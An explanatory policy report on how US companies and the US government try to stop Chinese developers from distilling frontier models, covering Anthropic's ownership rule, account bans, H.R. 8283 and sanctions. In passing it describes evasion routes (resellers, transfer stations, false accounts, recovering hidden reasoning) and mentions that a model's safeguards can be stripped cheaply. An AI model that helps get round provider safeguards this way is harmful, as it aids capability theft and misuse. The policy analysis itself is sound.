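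When Anthropic announced the ownership rule in 2025, an executive told the Financial Times that it would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Anthropic was much smaller then, with revenue of $1.382 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A loss of $200 million a year would have been about 4% of sales at that quarter's rate.

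Anthropic gives up these sums to enforce its rules, which makes its stated security concerns more credible. Losing the money also gives it a reason to enforce the rules less strictly, since it reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026 while asking investors to value its growth. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep rivals from copying Claude, so security is not its only reason for being willing to lose some customers.

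### The delay to GLM-5.5

The best public evidence that US companies' defenses have slowed a Chinese developer is a Reuters report carried by The Business Times on November 26, 2026. Two people familiar with the matter said Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

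GLM-5.5 seems to have had two delays with different causes. Zhipu missed its November date and then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year. The source blamed safeguards for part of that delay. New US limits on Chinese companies' access to computing power abroad then threatened to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If these dates are right, safeguards explain at most part of the first delay of about a month or two, and any longer delay would come mostly from the computing limits.

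The same report includes Moonshot's forecast of longer gaps between its releases. That forecast is based only on the loss of overseas computing power, so it provides no evidence about distillation or Anthropic's customer rules.

The claim about GLM-5.5 rests on one anonymous source, and Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters. An insider might prefer to blame American safeguards for an engineering problem. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as Zhipu's previous models, and that increase alone could cause delays. But a company accused of distillation has little to gain from admitting that it needs US models' answers, which makes the source's account somewhat more believable.

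Even if the source is right, the ownership rule may not be the cause. "Safeguards" could also mean hidden reasoning, altered answers or faster bans. The ownership rule was more than a year old by then, and Zhipu had released both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 while it was in force. Newer measures fit the timing better, since Anthropic announced new technical defenses in October 2026 and was checking more identities at about the same time.

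Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on November 23, again building on its existing model of 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If outside tests confirm this, the safeguards delayed one model without stopping Zhipu's progress. However, Zhipu may already have collected enough answers from US models for GLM-5.4, so its release does not prove that the company can do without them.

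### What the bans cost everyone else

Ordinary programmers in China cannot legally buy Claude from Anthropic. Many use it anyway, and can't predict whether they will keep their accounts. Yuan reports that users worry about their computer's time zone, language and even browser fonts. Yet one user said that all three of his accounts still worked, although he had a Chinese system, a Shanghai time zone and a note in Claude's memory that he lives in mainland China. In October, Claude's payment page began to offer UnionPay, China's main card network, and to accept Chinese billing addresses.

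The checks may also shut out people the rules allow to use Claude. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, lost their accounts after identity checks. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) found similar complaints on several social networks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason, and some of these users may have worked for a Russian company or connected from Russia.

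Chinese passport holders report mixed results from Anthropic's checks. According to EconoTimes, one user passed a check on October 31 but lost the account after a second check on November 12, while others kept theirs after showing Chinese passports. This does not look like a blanket ban on Chinese citizens, but users cannot tell what Anthropic is checking for. By November 12, the company had not published how many checks it had made or how many accounts it had closed as a result.

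Researchers in China are excluded regardless of their subject, so a biologist in Shanghai is as ineligible as an arms maker. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcast ChinaTalk in February 2025 that it would be possible to offer China AI through an API for uses such as drug discovery and energy production, while restricting military use. Yuan points out that Anthropic's policy is much stricter.

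A more selective policy would be difficult to enforce. Anthropic would have to trust that only the biologist was using the biologist's account, and a distiller could ask the same scientific questions to collect training data. However, a provider could limit each verified researcher to a modest number of requests. That would be enough for much scientific work but of little use to a company that wants millions of answers, unless it could recruit thousands of researchers.

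Excluding ordinary users may also help distillers. People who can't buy Claude directly become customers of transfer stations, where their requests help hide those of Chinese AI companies. The operators can also keep the conversations and sell them as training data. If Anthropic sold subscriptions in China, the transfer stations would lose some of these customers. But Chinese AI companies would also find it much easier to open accounts that looked legitimate, so the overall effect on distillation is uncertain.

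### Does exclusion speed up Chinese alternatives?

Critics argue that these bans create a protected market for Chinese AI companies. The AFP story in Free Malaysia Today says that the absence of ChatGPT and other OpenAI products from China spurred the growth of models by companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. When OpenAI announced its API block in 2024, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu offered free usage to developers who switched. Those developers brought revenue and feedback that might otherwise have gone to OpenAI.

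OpenAI's block plausibly won customers for Alibaba and Baidu, but Chinese policy would have protected these companies anyway. ChatGPT would struggle to meet China's political rules for public-facing AI products, and the Chinese government wants domestic suppliers. It is therefore hard to say how many customers the two companies gained because of the block.

Anthropic's ownership rule probably did even less to help Chinese AI developers. Claude was never available in mainland China, so the rule mainly affected Chinese-controlled companies elsewhere. If Anthropic is right that no other frontier company had such a rule, those companies could switch to another US provider or a Chinese one. If OpenAI and Google adopted the same rule, distillers would have fewer frontier models they could openly buy access to, but a Chinese-owned company in Thailand or Germany would have few options besides Chinese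 or open-weight models.

The bans could also lead to retaliation. According to Zhou's summary, Anthropic warned investors that Beijing might respond to US restrictions by limiting access to American models and platforms. Even without retaliation, the risk of losing an account without warning gives a Chinese company a reason to choose a domestic model, even if Claude is better.

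## What can governments add to the companies' own rules?

Anthropic can close an account that breaks its rules, but it has little power over the company behind the account. A government can penalize a foreign company without winning a lawsuit against it. It can also pursue resellers and data vendors that have no contract with Anthropic.

### Why suing is difficult

A customer that violates the terms of use by training a model on Claude's answers breaks a contract. But if Lantern, the invented Shenzhen company, gets its million answers through the Singaporean reseller, only the reseller has broken a contract with Anthropic, because Lantern never had one. SenseTime may be in Lantern's position with the transcripts it allegedly bought from data vendors.

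A lawsuit might achieve little even against a Chinese company that accepted the terms. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments, so if the company kept no assets in the US, Anthropic would need a Chinese court's help to collect damages. Anthropic would also have to prove its losses from the breach, but only the company can measure how much its model gained.

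Copyright applies even to people who never signed a contract, but it may not cover a model's answers. A US federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that a copyrighted work needs a human author, and the only human contribution to many of Claude's answers is the prompt.

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Anthropic sells ordinary answers to any eligible customer, so they are unlikely to qualify. The reasoning it hides is more likely to qualify, and Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly recovered some of it. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* calls it an open question whether extracted outputs count as trade secrets. The answer also matters for sanctions, because a January 2023 US law authorizes them for trade-secret theft.

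### Which measures are in force

The Commerce Department's Entity List is the US government's main trade blacklist. A US supplier needs a license to sell to a company on the list, and licenses are hard to get. The table shows the status of the main measures as of the latest public report.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo NSTM-4, April 23, 2026 | Promises AI companies information and help | In force, with no penalties |
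| State Department cable, April 24 | Has diplomats warn other governments | Reportedly sent |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Would name distillers publicly and allow sanctions | Proposal; not law in mid-November |
| Entity List additions, including DeepSeek | Would restrict US sales to more than 100 firms | Approved in 2025, still held back in June 2026 |
| Order to Anthropic, June 12 | Made it withdraw two models | Models restored July 1 |
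| Sanctions threat after the Moonshot accusation, July | Could cut companies off from US business | Threat only; no listing over distillation by mid-October |
| Bill on federal guidance, October | Would produce advice on stopping distillation | Proposal |
| Chip rule, November 16 | Restricts AI chip sales to foreign data centers | Issued as an interim final rule |

According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), NSTM-4 commits the government to sharing information with US AI companies about distillers and their tactics, helping the companies coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The memo is a policy statement to federal agencies, so it does not require companies to do anything. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI partly fulfilled these commitments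 by naming six companies and recommending defenses.

Kratsios also argued in the memo that better detection would leave distillers with unreliable models built on "fragile foundations", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. Better detection could deprive a developer of new answers, but it would not damage a finished model, which keeps whatever it learned from Claude.

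The next day, the State Department reportedly told US diplomats to warn their foreign counterparts about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the US needs allies' help against the networks outside China that supply access. Singapore's authorities, for example, could search a reseller's office there, which American officials cannot do, but a US warning does not oblige Singapore to act.

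The year's most forceful government action was against an American company. According to Lawfare's October analysis, the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. For 19 days Chinese developers could not collect new answers from those models, but honest customers could not use them either. Anthropic says Moonshot mostly queried the less powerful Opus models, which the order did not cover.

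The Commerce Department could perhaps use the same power to make every US provider check who owns its customers, as Anthropic already does voluntarily. That would stop Lantern's Singapore subsidiary from openly buying access to GPT or Gemini. H.R. 8283 contains no such requirement.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the chip rule. The rule could slow Chinese developers by limiting the computing power they can rent overseas, though it does not directly concern distillation.

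### How H.R. 8283 would work

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on April 15. It defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorization to train or improve another model, if the querying does at least one of these things:

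- It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits.
- It uses fraudulent or unauthorized credentials.
- It breaks terms that specifically prohibit using the outputs to train another model.

Officials could infer the purpose of requests from their volume and pattern, their focus on particular skills, the use of coordinated accounts, or timing that matches another model's development schedule. The bill also covers foreign companies that knowingly supply accounts to users whom a provider excludes because of their location. It exempts services that only help people in places like China reach the internet for free expression, which would protect many VPNs.

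If the president signed the bill on January 1, 2027, the government would have until June 30 to determine which foreign companies had extracted capabilities or sold access. By July 30 it would have to report to Congress, publish advice on defenses and vote on additions to the Entity List. It would also publish a list of attackers. The president could freeze their property in the US and ban Americans from dealing with them, but would not have to.

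The required vote applies only to attacks after the government finishes its first assessment. If that assessment took the full 180 days, the committee would be voting on at most 30 days of conduct. Alibaba's mid-2026 campaign could expose the company to sanctions, but the bill would not require a vote on listing Alibaba for that campaign. The Commerce Department could still list the company under its existing powers.

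Just Security values the assessment because it would turn secret evidence into a record that Congress and the public can examine, including findings on how much each company relies on distillation. Those findings would help fill the largest gap in the public evidence. However, the bill as introduced would require officials to report the methods, number and consequences of attacks, but not explicitly how much any model gained from them, so they could comply by repeating the providers' counts.

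The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 by a vote of 43–0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). In June, Huizenga offered it as an amendment to the annual defense bill, with the Commerce Department in charge instead of the State Department (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). It is unclear whether the House accepted the amendment. By mid-October, the House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On November 15, Hansen was still urging the government to pass H.R. 8283 (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

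A milder bipartisan proposal from October would have NIST, the federal standards agency, develop guidance on distillation. It would also bring companies together on cyber defense, Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

### Would a threat of sanctions stop anyone?

The government already has the power to blacklist companies but has hesitated to use it. An interagency panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other firms in 2025. In June 2026, Stan reported that the administration had held off because it feared raising tensions with Beijing. The panel's decision involved more than distillation, since it considered these firms national-security risks and the case against DeepSeek included its alleged support for the Chinese military.

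A month later, after the White House accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5, Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened Chinese distillers more generally, writing that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when covert distillation amounts to theft, according to Axios. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US had not listed any company over distillation.

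On purely financial grounds, a threat stops a company if its expected loss is larger than what it gains from distillation:

$$pL > G,$$

where $p$ is the probability of sanctions as the company sees it, $L$ is what they would cost and $G$ is the gain. As an invented example, suppose distillation is worth $200 million to a company that would lose $5 billion under full sanctions. The company should stop if it puts the chance of sanctions above 4%. A company with only $150 million at risk would have no financial reason to stop, even if sanctions were certain.

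Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, probably has much more to lose than Zhipu, which has been on the Entity List since January 2025. Zhipu's case also suggests that a listing does little to prevent distillation, since the campaign Anthropic attributes to the company took place in mid-2026, well over a year after the listing. However, the US did not list Zhipu for distillation, and Zhipu might have advanced faster with free access to American chips.

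Just Security argues that the president should have discretion over sanctions so that he can offer to withhold them if a company stops distilling. The offer gives a company a reason to stop only if it believes he would otherwise impose them. Each time Washington approves a listing but doesn't carry it out, Chinese companies have reason to lower their estimate of $p$. They can also expect Washington to trade penalties for other concessions. The Next Web pointed out that NSTM-4 came three weeks before a planned summit between Trump and Xi, and that Beijing wanted more than 1,000 Chinese firms taken off US blacklists.

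### Does antitrust law stop companies from sharing evidence?

US antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that AI companies shared little about distillation because they were unsure what the law let them exchange. Even so, by early April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun warning one another of attack patterns through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to The Next Web.

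The legal risk depends on what the companies exchange. If OpenAI tells Anthropic which stolen payment cards a group of fake accounts used, both can stop fraud without revealing their prices. If they agreed never to sell to Lantern, a court might treat that as a boycott organized by competitors.

According to a Just Security article, narrow sharing of security data will probably survive a court's "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But each case needs its own analysis, and cautious company lawyers will slow the sharing down. The article's author works at the Law Reform Institute, which has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance. In 2014 the two agencies said in a joint statement that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and Congress wrote that position into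 law in 2015.

A similar statement on distillation would take the government little effort. In NSTM-4, the government promises to help companies coordinate, but a memo cannot change antitrust law. H.R. 8283 would set up a confidential channel between AI companies and the Commerce Department. The channel would help one provider learn from another's evidence only if the department passed warnings on.

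### Can penalties spare legitimate distillation?

The administration says it wants to punish covert, large-scale distillation while still supporting ordinary distillation and open-weight models. H.R. 8283 partly makes the same distinction. It exempts training that the model's owner allows and protects only closed models, so distilling OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss would not count as an attack under the bill.

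But the bill's definition covers more than fraud. Suppose a start-up in Paris buys access to GPT under its own name and trains a customer-service model on 5,000 of the answers, even though the terms forbid this. The bill would call this a model extraction attack and make the start-up an "entity of concern". That term includes any foreign person who conducts such an attack, with or without ties to China. An American start-up that did the same would not be one, because it isn't foreign.

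*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news story, reports experts' objections to this approach. They argue that terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often, so they are an unclear basis for federal sanctions. The experts would require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. This definition would spare the Paris start-up and still cover the campaigns that Anthropic describes. However, it could miss the German company in the earlier example if that company bought access honestly and then sent Lantern a million answers.

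The critics also want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research, and a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. The bill bars officials from publishing a provider's confidential information without the provider's permission, so a company could appear on the public list while the records behind the accusation stayed secret. The apparent errors in the September advisory are a good reason to let outsiders check such claims.

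### Can companies that trained on others' work object?

US AI companies generally defend training on other people's books and articles as fair use, which needs no permission. A Chinese developer can make the same argument about training on Claude's answers. Johnson (2026) calls questions about who owns the data in AI systems "fraught" in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*.

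In 2025, the judge in a lawsuit that Anthropic later settled ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The same reasoning suggests that Anthropic has a weak complaint about other developers training on its models' outputs, and a stronger one about their use of false accounts and stolen payment cards.

A president can justify sanctions on national-security grounds whatever the companies have done, so sanctions do not depend on settling this question. It matters more in diplomacy, because governments that hear the State Department's warning will also hear Beijing's charge of a double standard. That charge is easier to answer if Washington objects to fraud rather than to learning from another model.

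### Do sanctions reach weights already published?

Sanctions on Moonshot could stop American companies from paying it or signing licenses with it, but they could not remove copies of Kimi K3 that people already have. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models with Huawei network equipment. Small US carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress's 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace it. The committee expects models to be harder to trace than equipment because people can alter them, rename them and build them into other products.

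Zhipu's listing did not stop it from publishing powerful models either. According to the committee, an American AI developer found in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. Anyone can remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

Penalties on one company also do little to stop others from learning from its work. Just Security cites an analysis of how Chinese labs adopt capabilities from one another through published methods and open weights. If the United States sanctioned Moonshot, DeepSeek could still run Moonshot's K3 on its own machines and train on the answers.

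Sanctions could affect a company's later models by reducing its income or access to chips. They would also create problems for American firms that have built products on Chinese models. Cursor, which built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, would need to know whether it could keep using the model and whether it could still deal with Moonshot. Just Security recommends transition periods and general licenses, which are standing permissions for certain kinds of business. These would protect companies like Cursor but weaken the sanctions.

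### How China has responded

Beijing has rejected the accusations and threatened to retaliate. Within days of Bessent's post, the state newspaper China Daily ran the headline *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). In September, after the joint advisory, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale.

The administration's fear that listing DeepSeek would provoke Beijing was reasonable. In June, after Washington expanded a separate list of Chinese companies with alleged military ties, China's Commerce Ministry put ten US firms on its own export control list, as Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reports. The ten include drone makers, defense contractors and two rare-earth companies. Chinese exporters may no longer sell them dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses,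 and the ban also covers people in other countries who pass on such goods from China.

Beijing could also restrict access to the models themselves. The House Homeland Security Committee says China has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models, and that some new Chinese licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable.

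Such limits would achieve some of the US government's aims, because fewer American companies would come to depend on new Chinese models and fewer criminals could download them. But the Chinese army and police could still use the models. Outside researchers would also find it harder to test them for dangerous abilities or for traces of Claude's answers, since some of the best tests require access to the weights.
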